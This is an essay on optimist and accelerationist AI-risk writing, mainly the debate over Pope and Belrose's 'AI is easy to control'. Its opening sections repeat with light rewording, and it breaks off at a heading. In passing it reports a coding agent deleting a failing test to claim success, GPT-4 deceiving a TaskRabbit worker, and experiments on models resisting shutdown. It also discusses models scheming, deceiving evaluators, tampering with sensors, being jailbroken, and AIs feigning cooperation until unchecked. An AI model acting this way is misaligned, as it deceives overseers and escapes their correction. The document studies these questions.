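# Optimist and accelerationist essays on AI: research, persuasion and the standard applied to them

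## What are these essays, and what fault do critics find in AI-risk writing?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, machine-learning researchers, investors and company founders have written many informal essays about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be and what governments should do about it. Optimists argue that AI will be easy to control, or that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Accelerationists argue that AI progress should go faster or face fewer restraints. Both are responding to an older pessimist literature, whose writers expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless somebody changes or stops its development. Critics accuse the pessimists of passing off persuasion as research, and it is fair to ask whether the optimists do the same.

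The essays often run to several thousand words and appear without peer review on forums, personal websites, newsletters and company blogs. Much of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community (people who try to reason better, and who took up AI risk early), and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of the peer-reviewed literature, leaves out both forums but concedes that they are central for certain communities. Even before the current AI boom, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as "informally written".

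AI-safety researchers who don't send their work to journals mostly avoid them because they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years anywhere else. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, heard other reasons when he asked researchers in 2023. They said that the people worth talking to were already their colleagues, that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and that they were busy. The distinction between posts and papers is also less clear than it sounds. Under *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post that urges researchers to publish formally, one commenter says that many peer-reviewed machine-learning papers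 come with a blog post, and doubts that academics ignore such posts.

Effective accelerationism, an idea from the internet, has also reached lawmakers. According to openparliament.ca's *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?*, a Canadian member of parliament put that question to a committee witness. The member gave a hostile description of the doctrine, calling it a mantra of the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun that industry should regulate itself.

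### Alignment, existential risk and p(doom)

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success shows poor alignment. In their essay "AI is easy to control", machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose use the word a little more broadly, to mean instilling human values into an AI. They distinguish this from control in the strict sense, which they acknowledge might fail simply because an AI thinks faster than people can supervise. The passage appears in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply.

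An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, such as a future in which people survive but have permanently lost all power over their affairs.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The term began as forum shorthand and now appears in newspapers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this figure, but the summary at the top of the article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which is a different forecast.

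Hubinger's 10% is not directly comparable with the 10% median from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, because they are answers to different questions. The survey asked published AI researchers for the chance that AI will, at any time in the future, cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); the median a year earlier had been 5%. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. About one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents people at the leading companies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four wordings of the question produced similar medians in 2023, so the phrasing alone probably does not explain the result. The answers are still opinions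 about an event without precedent.

A forecast can be much more specific than that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 70%. That claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. If 2050 ends without such an event, the people who gave high numbers lose credibility. However, the question covers a far smaller disaster than the one people argue about.

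### Three groups of writers

The technical optimists, including Pope and Belrose, work on machine learning and argue from how developers train and inspect models. Pope and Belrose put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this figure in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Accelerationists base their case on growth, and the most vocal of them belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and treats faster technological growth as a duty. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the forum of the effective altruists (a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources), says that e/acc has taken over from DeepMind and OpenAI in promoting AI techno-optimism. According to the post, the two companies began as grand projects to build general intelligence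 and have since become more like ordinary businesses.

Founders of AI companies also write about the technology they sell. Not all of them write optimist essays, even when they call themselves optimists. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls himself a "true technology optimist". He means that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do) is possible and may come soon. But he is also frightened of the technology, and compares the newest models to a pile of clothes on a chair that starts to move in the dark. He is therefore an optimist about what AI can do, but not about its safety, which is the sense used above.

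The first two groups are distinct, though readers often treat them as one. Byrnes replies to Pope and Belrose that an easy technical solution would still leave competition between developers and failures of coordination. Someone who accepts both their technical claims and his reply thinks that alignment is easy but has a reason to want AI to arrive slowly. A writer can also coherently argue for speed without mentioning alignment, solely on the grounds that patients will die waiting for new medicines. People who want speed don't have to belong to e/acc, either. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to accelerate or slow AI, but still considers himself one of them.

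### The complaint, in four charges

Critics accuse pessimist writers of four faults: failing to distinguish findings from speculation, making claims that nobody can test, publishing work that nobody outside their circle reviews, and presenting policy demands with the authority of research.

The most careful version of this criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training or tests in order to pursue other goals later, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when devoted researchers collected striking anecdotes and ran few controls. Summerfield and colleagues criticise experimental papers rather than essays, and they do so because they take the risk seriously. But the pessimist essays rely on such experiments, so the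 criticisms apply to them indirectly. A blunter version is *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the effective altruists' forum that objects to stories, home-made forecasting models and sweeping demands.

A story about GPT-4 illustrates the first charge well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model had tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and had deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. Summerfield and colleagues point out that retellings usually leave out the researcher who suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web itself. It is less clear how much of this is the original writers' fault. Apollo Research opened one widely cited post by warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper would be, but such a warning does not stop other people from quoting the result as firmer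 than it is. The forum post describes a subtler mistake, which is to use evidence for one claim as evidence for another, as when measured progress on a limited set of programming tasks is turned into a forecast about all work.

Summerfield and colleagues say that the field has a definition of scheming but no clear theory of what would count as evidence for it. They give the case of a model that researchers instruct both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down. The model wavers, and the researchers report that it resists shutdown. If a model wavered in the same way after being told to recommend dessert A and also told that dessert B is better, the finding would be formally the same, but nobody would call it an existential risk. I think the dessert example supports their criticism but also provides a design for the missing control experiment.

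## What are these essays, and what fault do critics find in AI-risk writing?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, machine-learning researchers, investors and company founders have written many informal essays about how dangerous advanced AI will be and what governments should do about it. Optimists argue that AI will be easy to control, or that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists argue that AI progress should go faster or face fewer restraints. Both are responding to older writing by pessimists, who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless people change or stop its development. Critics accuse the pessimists of presenting persuasion as research, and it is fair to ask whether the optimists do the same.

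The essays often run to several thousand words and appear without peer review on forums, personal websites, newsletters and company blogs. Much of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community (people who try to reason better, and who took up AI risk early), and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of the peer-reviewed literature, concedes that both forums are central for certain communities, though it leaves them out. In 2020, before the current AI boom, the technical research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as "informally written".

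Writers often don't send this work to journals, mostly because journals are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years anywhere else. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported other reasons in 2023, including that the people worth talking to were already colleagues, nobody knew how to write a machine-learning paper, and everyone was busy. Posts and papers are also less distinct than they sound. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post in favour of formal publication, points out that many peer-reviewed machine-learning papers come with a blog post, and doubts that academics ignore such posts.

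Effective accelerationism, an idea from the internet, has also reached lawmakers. According to openparliament.ca's *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?*, a Canadian member of parliament put that question to a committee witness. In a hostile summary, the member described the doctrine as a mantra of the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun that industry should regulate itself.

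### Alignment, existential risk and p(doom)

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test in order to report success does badly by this standard. In their essay "AI is easy to control", the machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose use the word a little more broadly, to mean instilling human values into an AI. They distinguish this from control in the strict sense, which they accept might fail simply because an AI thinks faster than people can supervise. The passage appears in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply.

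An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, such as a future where people survive but have lost all power over their affairs for good.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The term began as forum shorthand and now appears in newspapers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the figure, but the summary at the top has "this decade" instead, which is a different forecast.

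People compare such numbers more freely than they should. The research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers for the chance, with no deadline, that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); the median in the 2023 survey was 5%. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. About one in ten of those on the mailing list replied, and AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies. In its *FAQ*, the group says that four wordings of the question produced similar medians in 2023, so the phrasing alone probably does not explain the result. But the answers remain opinions about an unprecedented event, and they can't be compared directly with Hubinger's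 10%, which answered a different question.

A forecast can be much more precise than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 70%. A flat prediction that such an event will happen would be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it wrong, and even a forecaster who says 62% can gain or lose credit when 2050 ends. The drawback is that the question covers a far smaller disaster than the one people argue about.

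### Three groups of writers

The technical optimists, including Pope and Belrose, work on machine learning and base their arguments on how developers train and inspect models. Pope and Belrose put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, as the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes notes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Accelerationists base their case on growth. The most vocal belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and treats faster technological growth as a duty. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the forum of the effective altruists (a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources), describes e/acc as having replaced DeepMind and OpenAI as the champion of AI techno-optimism after profit and products took over at those companies.

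Some founders also write about the technology they sell. Not all of them write optimist essays, and the word "optimist" can mislead. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls himself a "true technology optimist", by which he means that he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do) is possible and may come soon. He also compares the newest models to a pile of clothes on a chair that starts to move in the dark. He is confident about what the technology can do and frightened of it, so he is not an optimist about safety in the sense used above.

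The first two groups should be kept distinct, though readers often treat them as one. Byrnes replies to Pope and Belrose that an easy technical solution would still leave competition between developers and failures of coordination. Someone who accepts both their technical claims and his reply thinks that alignment is easy but has a reason to want AI to arrive slowly. A writer can just as coherently argue for speed solely on the ground that patients will die waiting for new medicines, without mentioning alignment. Wanting speed doesn't require belonging to e/acc, either. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running thread on the effective altruists' forum, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to accelerate or slow AI, but still counts himself as one.

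### The complaint, in four charges

Critics say that pessimist writers do not distinguish findings from speculation, make claims that nobody can test, publish work that nobody outside their circle reviews, and present policy demands with the authority of research.

The most careful criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training or tests in order to pursue other goals later, with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which devoted researchers collected striking anecdotes and ran few controls. Summerfield and colleagues criticise experimental papers rather than essays, and do so because they take the risk seriously. Their criticisms also apply indirectly to essays that cite such experiments. *Beware of non-evidence-based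 argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is blunter and objects to stories, home-made forecasting models and sweeping demands.

A story about GPT-4 illustrates the first charge. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model had tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and had deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do. It is less clear how much of this is the original writers' fault. Apollo Research opened one widely cited post with a warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper would be, but such a warning does not stop others from quoting the result as firmer than it is. The forum post describes a subtler slip, in which writers use evidence for one claim to support another,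 as when they treat progress on a limited set of programming tasks as the basis for a forecast about every kind of work.

Summerfield and colleagues say that the field has a definition of scheming but no clear theory of what would count as evidence for it. In their example, a model is instructed both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down. It wavers, and the researchers report that it tries to avoid shutdown. If a model told to recommend dessert A, and also told that dessert B is better, wavered in the same way, the finding would be formally the same, but nobody would call it an existential risk. The dessert example is also a design for the missing control experiment. Predictions of extinction are harder to test this way, and Andreessen dismisses them all as unfalsifiable, according to the reconstruction of his case in *Why They Disagree* (2025).

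The third charge, about outside review, is partly a matter of record. Summerfield and colleagues could find no formal peer review of any of the primary studies they discuss as evidence for scheming, and most of those studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors. Transformer reports that a few donors pay for much of the field and that its members often work, live and go out with one another. A commenter on the article objected that most trainees of MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, do publish at main conferences. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes even mainstream AI's peer review as informal and "light-touch", with little reward for negative results or sharp criticism.

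The philosopher David Thorstad, whose view appears in *Disciplined iconoclasm*, thinks that academic publishing brings a rigour that blogs and forums lack. He may well be right, but the criticism would then apply to both sides of this dispute. The philosophical study *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that criticism of existential-risk worries also appears largely in the media and in opinion pieces, and has received little academic attention. Blog posts by optimists and pessimists alike have usually had no formal review.

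*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that people who rely mostly on intuition and guesses often call for drastic action, and that policy should instead rest on results that withstand wider scrutiny and replication. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, which somebody has to make on whatever evidence there is. The essay's writer answered that money for AI risk could go to causes with better proof behind them, and neither persuaded the other. The commenter does seem right that weak evidence doesn't rule out a recommendation, since otherwise nobody could recommend anything about a new technology. Still, readers must be able to see how weak the evidence is, and that narrower criticism remains serious.

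### A six-question test

The six questions below were written for this reference, and none of these critics proposed them as a set. They test for blending, which means mixing findings, forecasts, values and policy demands so that a reader cannot tell which support which. Peer review is not a criterion because nearly every essay of this kind would fail it, but questions 2 and 3 cover what a competent referee would have asked for. The sample sentences are invented.

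1. Does the author mark finding, forecast, value and recommendation apart? "Models follow instructions far better than they did in 2022, so the next generation will be safe and Congress should leave it alone." That is a finding, a forecast and a recommendation in one breath, and the value judgement behind them, that speed is worth the remaining risk, never appears.
2. Is there evidence a reader can check for the claim that carries the argument? "Anyone who has worked with these systems knows that they want nothing." A reader who has not worked with them can only take the writer's word. A link to test results would help, provided that the tests bear on this claim and not on an easier one nearby.
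3. Does the author state and answer the strongest opposing argument? "The optimists have shares to sell, and there is no more to their case than that." Some of them do have shares to sell. Their arguments about training are still there the next morning.
4. Does the author say what would change their mind? "If models hid their errors from overseers in one ordinary run out of a hundred, I would give this argument up." This one passes, and a critic can go and count.
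5. Does the recommendation follow without unstated premises? "Nobody can prove that a superhuman system will obey us, so every large training run must stop." The writer also needs it to be true that large runs lead to such systems, that a halt would hold across countries, and that the time gained would be of use. All of that may be so, but it has to be on the page.
6. Does the author disclose their interests? "I own shares in two of the companies that I praise below." The praise may be perfectly sound, and the reader now knows to check it. Transformer does this in its article on insularity, with a note that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a large donor to the field under discussion.

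An essay that gets a "no" on any of these questions can still reach a true conclusion, and even a scrupulous essay can start from a false premise.

The test does not fault advocacy either. A writer who opens with "I want Congress to reject this bill, and here is why" has told the reader what kind of document follows, and can still answer all six questions. A writer can also state what a document is not mainly trying to argue. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda by researchers who care about existential risk, says near the start that its primary goal is not to make the case that such risk is likely, so readers who want that case know to look elsewhere.

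## What does “AI is easy to control” claim, and on what evidence?

In late 2023 Pope and Belrose launched a website called AI Optimism and published "AI is easy to control" on it. Pope had recently won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for a critique of the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many new fields while its values drift away from human ones. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of Pope, also reports that he and some others who don't think AI dooms humanity wanted to collect resources that present this view and to promote it in public debate. The essay was therefore open advocacy by people who knew the technical subject well.

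Pope and Belrose argue that developers can shape an AI far more precisely than parents can shape a child, because they can read and change every number inside it, and that even parents mostly succeed. They add that researchers can experiment on an AI repeatedly, and that each generation of AI can help people control the next. They conclude that even superhuman AI will remain much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 1%. Nobody had a superhuman AI to experiment on in 2023, so this conclusion depends on known properties of training, an analogy with human upbringing, and a good deal of judgement.

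### What "white box" means

A neural network uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers train it by gradient descent, which repeats the same procedure a huge number of times. The network produces an output, and a formula turns its mistakes into a single number, the loss. For every weight, the algorithm calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the full set of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one per weight) and η is a small step size.

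Pope and Belrose call this white-box optimisation because the calculation uses the network's internals. In their terms, a parent is a black-box optimiser, since a parent can reward or punish what a child does but cannot adjust the child's synapses. This step of the argument is the best supported because it describes how training works.

Critics dispute what white-box access implies. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, wants both sides to drop the terms "white box" and "black box", which different fields use differently. He instead offers two facts he hopes everyone can accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even to a mouse's brain. The second is that if the model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", it might take decades of work to explain why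 satisfactorily. Byrnes adds that aeroplane designers could explain an odd tendency in their aircraft much sooner. Kaj Sotala, a commenter, thought researchers might have good tools for such explanations in less than a decade, but did not dispute that the explanation was missing in 2023.

A shorter and ruder reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, concentrates on this missing explanation. Commenters call its writer Nate, and he is almost certainly Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist. He thinks that having an AI's weights is very far from understanding what goes on in them. He also thinks that research on the inside of AIs will lead to ways to make them more capable before it leads to ways to align them.

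Pope answered that Soares had completely misunderstood the point. The white-box claim is that white-box optimisers control things better than black-box optimisers, even when the person using them has no idea how the system works. It has almost nothing to do with interpretability, the research field that tries to explain what networks compute. Pope is right about this, and Soares admits that he only skimmed the essay.

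The lack of understanding still matters to Pope's version of the claim, because gradient descent lowers whatever loss the developers have chosen. If they can't tell an honest model from one that merely appears honest, they can't choose a loss that separates the two, however precise the optimiser is. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, raises this problem in a comment under Byrnes's post. He worries that a model trained to produce outputs that look good to human evaluators will learn to deceive them, for example by introducing subtle errors that earn too high a score or by tampering with the sensors they rely on. Byrnes's advice to drop the phrase therefore seems sensible, since "developers can adjust every weight" is true and doesn't suggest that they know which adjustment they need.

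### Would training remove a secret plot?

Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent works against the case that worries pessimists most, an AI that is secretly planning to kill you. They write that gradient descent "will notice this" and make the plan less likely, because it can rebuild the circuitry behind the plot into circuits that improve performance. By "notice" they mean that a plot takes up weights that could be doing something useful, so the small steps that lower the loss tend to repurpose those weights.

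Part of this is a known property of training. Marks agrees that unrewarded thinking is probably harder for an AI to preserve under gradient-based training than under evolution. But the slope for each weight depends only on how that weight affects the loss during training, so a plot that affects nothing has slopes close to zero. Networks reuse the same weights for many purposes, so training may still disturb the plot, but only by accident.

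Scheming is the harder case because the hidden goal helps produce the good behaviour. Removing the goal would then raise the loss unless an honest motive produced the same behaviour. Pope and Belrose's argument therefore depends on networks naturally learning honest motives first, which is a judgement about networks and doesn't follow from the formula. Marks doesn't count the argument as strong evidence, because he has too little confidence in anyone's understanding of these natural tendencies or in how Pope and Belrose argue from them. He adds that scheming is not his main worry. The claim was a prediction in 2023, and researchers have since tested it on models with deliberately planted hidden goals.

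Byrnes offers a counterexample from biology, which is that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of thoughts in the meantime don't necessarily overwrite it. He guesses that this is because brains mainly edit desires by something like temporal-difference learning, which corrects a forecast of future reward whenever events turn out better or worse than predicted. He considers this much cruder than gradient descent.

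Belrose found this confusing, and asked in a reply under the post why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how Byrnes knows that it doesn't. The second question is fair, because introspection is poor evidence about synapses. The first does little to help Belrose, because if a learning system can work well and still leave secret desires in place, as the human one apparently does, the essay has to explain why an AI would be different, and "we adjust its weights directly" only begins to explain that.

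### The comparison with children

Pope and Belrose support their optimism with an analogy to human upbringing. Adults give children role models, rewards and punishments without access to the brain's wiring. Some people are still selfish when they can get away with it, and children sometimes rebel for the sake of it, but most people absorb the values of their culture and behave reasonably well towards others. Pope and Belrose argue that if such crude methods work this well, far more precise methods should work better.

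Byrnes thinks this argument mixes two explanations of how children become kind adults. The first is that evolution has given people innate drives to fit in, imitate role models and care about others. The second is that parents and society gradually shape children into kind adults. He favours the first. Parents can certainly damage a child through malnutrition or lead dust, but he thinks crediting them with the child's kindness as an adult is almost as absurd as crediting them with the child's four-chambered heart.

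This objection is serious because the analogy assumes that crude training is the main reason most people are decent. If the main reason is instead the drives they evolved, their decency is evidence that good innate drives produce good adults, but it is little evidence of how well crude training works on a system without those drives.

Pope and Belrose answer that developers supply the drives themselves, writing, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Byrnes could not work out what this would mean for a brain-like AI, and was not quite sure what it meant even for a language model. Belrose explained in the same reply that it just means developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry with white-box optimisers. On that reading, the sentence adds nothing to the first step of the argument.

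"AI is easy to control" also stresses that human innate drives are simple. Byrnes agrees, and estimates that the part concerned with compassion and the like would fit into a few hundred lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program). But nobody knows what those lines are, and he asks why a simple solution should comfort people who don't have it. Sotala suggests that simple drives would take less trial and error to reproduce in an AI. That seems right, but somebody would still have to do the research, even if it took less time.

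Byrnes suspects that Pope and Belrose see a closer link through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's outputs and training pushes it towards outputs that score well. In his view, RLHF approximates the preferences of human adults, which are quite different from innate drives. An innate drive for laughter might involve hormones and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, while the raters supply an adult's sense of humour. He thinks that anyone who believes RLHF captures adult preferences well should argue for that directly, and says he might even agree. He doesn't offer the difference as an argument for doom.

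Marks sees a different weakness, even if upbringing does matter more than innate drives. People grow up among others of roughly equal ability and need their cooperation, which may be why they come to value it. AIs will deal with a great many other AIs, so by the same reasoning they might come to care about one another rather than about people.

Pope has also committed himself to a strict standard for analogies. When Soares compared a well-behaved AI to squirrels that haven't invented birth control but might if they became clever enough, Pope replied that evolution and machine learning have different causal structures, so we can't infer from one what will happen in the other. The same objection applies to comparing AI training with raising children, since children do not learn by gradient descent on a written loss either. Pope and Belrose can reply that they use the comparison only to show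 that even poor tools often succeed, which is a weaker claim than a prediction. But their argument still requires the causes of human decency to have some counterpart in AI training, which Byrnes and Marks question.

### Learning values and adopting them

The essay also discusses how easily an AI learns human values. Soares read this part as a familiar confusion. He wrote that nobody doubts an advanced AI will be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. According to the forum's automatically generated summary, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* also objects that learning human values does not make an AI adopt them as goals.

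Pope denied that he and Belrose had made this mistake. He said they were claiming that human values are easy for a network to learn and easy to connect to its decisions, so an AI that gradually becomes more capable will be aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation by itself. This is a much more interesting claim than the one Soares attacked, and experiments could provide evidence against it, for instance if increasingly large models regularly learned to exploit their overseers before they learned to care about the overseers' interests. But Pope gives no evidence in his reply that alignment will come first.

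Marks accepts that AIs should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements, but he describes a case that Pope would need to rule out. In it, a model knows that its overseers have a thumbs-up button, and throughout training they press it exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value either the overseers' happiness or the button press. Both ideas are simple for an AI that knows enough about the world, and the training data cannot distinguish them. Marks also expects the problem to appear suddenly as models grow, because a model can't value the button press until it knows that the button exists. If he is right, good behaviour in a smaller model would be weak evidence about how its larger successor will behave.

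### Experiments, resets and jailbreaks

Pope and Belrose say that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI, test it in many simulated environments and reset its memory each time, so that it can't adapt to them. Psychologists can do nothing like this with people. The claim about resets is correct for a model whose weights stay fixed after training. Pope and Belrose also say that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment", meaning everything it reads, sees or hears.

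Byrnes objects that many other AI systems, and the kind he expects in future, keep changing their weights while they work. Once such a system has read the morning newspaper, it is different from the one in the experiment, so the old results are at least open to question. Controlling its inputs would also give less control over what it learns. Byrnes can have a new idea about string theory while lying in bed, and an AI that could do the same would be learning without new input.

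Belrose replied to the point about resets in the same thread, saying that researchers can let the AI learn for a while in different environments as part of the experiment and see what happens. This kind of learning is less stable, but the instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. A pessimist would need a specific reason to expect alignment to suffer much more, and in ways that testing would miss. Sotala made the related point that someone who had studied him for a year, with access to his thoughts and the power to reset his memory, could still predict him after he had read a newspaper.

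Byrnes accepted the newspaper comparison but said a better one is how a person's values change over years. He expects companies to want general-purpose AIs that learn each job as they go, as a start-up founder does, and no standard test before release could cover all those jobs. Belrose's method works well for short periods of learning but is less convincing for an AI that spends years in a role nobody simulated.

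On inputs, Belrose pointed out that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short, force it to explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. These are real advantages over the methods available for controlling people. But they apply mostly in the laboratory, and Marks worries mainly about the period after release, when an AI much cleverer than any human has interactions that are difficult to monitor. Soares doubts that even the laboratory would be secure, because a capable AI could find ways to tell a simulation from a real opportunity.

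Pope and Belrose also say that jailbreaks, the prompts users write to get a model to break its developer's rules, are no evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way to control an AI. Marks objected that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text, and failed to get one. A commenter defended the essay, replying that the person is in charge throughout and the AI isn't jailbreaking itself. Both can be right, because a jailbroken model is under its user's control but not its developer's. Breaking the developer's limits is a failure of alignment in the usual sense, so the example cannot support a general claim that alignment is easy.

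### From one generation to the next

All the evidence so far concerns systems that people can still supervise. Pope and Belrose extend their argument to superhuman AI through a process usually called bootstrapping, in which each generation of controllable AI helps control the next. It seems to them that this process can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, quotes this passage in his comments on Byrnes's post and separates two meanings of control. He thinks the argument works if every generation can make sure that its successor shares its aims. But people might achieve only a weaker kind of control, in which monitoring and other safeguards get useful work out of a new AI while preventing it from causing a catastrophe. That kind doesn't obviously pass from one generation to the next. For example, every AI more intelligent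 than humans might be secretly hostile. Control would appear to work in the early generations, which would cooperate while people could check their work, but the AIs would turn on people once their tasks became too hard to check.

Greenblatt thinks that AIs at about human level could greatly speed up safety research, and says this should make people more hopeful about what comes after. He is unsure whether the speedup would be enough, because staying safe from AIs one step more intelligent than humans might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years.

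Marks guesses that bootstrapping is his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose. He also hopes it will work, but says that without a concrete proposal and an argument for it, a probability under 1% for failure at this step doesn't seem right. He asked them to include a case for bootstrapping in their promised document on pessimistic arguments, one that went beyond a feeling that repeated design and correction should work. Belrose's long reply in the same thread answers Byrnes point by point but doesn't address this request. The essay's conclusion needs support at this step more than at any other, and the quoted passage gives only two sentences of it.

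### Does the essay apply only to language models?

Byrnes's more general complaint is that Pope and Belrose repeatedly use properties of 2023 language models as evidence about powerful future AI. Those models learned mostly by predicting human text, with some later adjustment from human ratings. He says the essay no longer applies if future AI learns in a substantially different way, a condition the essay never mentions.

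The alternative he has in mind is "brain-like AGI". One part of such a system chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, and both draw on a learned model of the world. He lists several differences from a language model. A language model that has had only its main training outputs whatever text it expects to see, whereas people imitate others only when they want to. Expectations and desires are separate in a brain but hard to distinguish in a language model. Thinking about a hard problem for ten minutes also changes a person's brain, and that change is part of how the thinking works.

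He asked Pope and Belrose to state clearly that they would disavow the essay if the most powerful AI turned out to differ from language models in such ways. He later explained that disavowing it would not mean conceding that the new kind of AI was hard to control, only that somebody would have to write a new essay about it. He says people are already trying to build other kinds of AI and read the essay as confirmation that their work is almost free of risk. In a comment he describes someone who decides that language models are safe, adds open-ended reinforcement learning to make them more powerful, and never checks whether the original reasons for thinking them safe still hold.

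Belrose denied that the arguments depend on AGI resembling a language model. Belrose wrote that they apply "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization" to align the system, which would include Byrnes's brain-like AI. Belrose thinks that even if people could only use prompts, AIs would be easier to control than humans, because people could run many controlled experiments on the AIs.

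Byrnes and Belrose are each right about a different part of the essay. An artificial version of Byrnes's system would still consist of weights that developers can read and adjust, so the first step still applies, as Belrose says. The step about secret plots applies less well, because it depends heavily on what the optimiser reduces, and an error in forecasting reward is a vaguer guide to an AI's motives than an error in predicting the next word of a text. The claim about resets needs the changes that Belrose proposed. Belrose's answer therefore extends the claim to more kinds of AI without adding evidence, and the essay would have been better if it had stated which steps need which kind of AI.

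Byrnes's objection applies to future AI that learns differently from the language models of 2023. If future AI does learn as they did, he finds many of the essay's optimistic arguments plausible, but also some pessimistic arguments, and he leaves that debate to others.

### Where the 1% comes from

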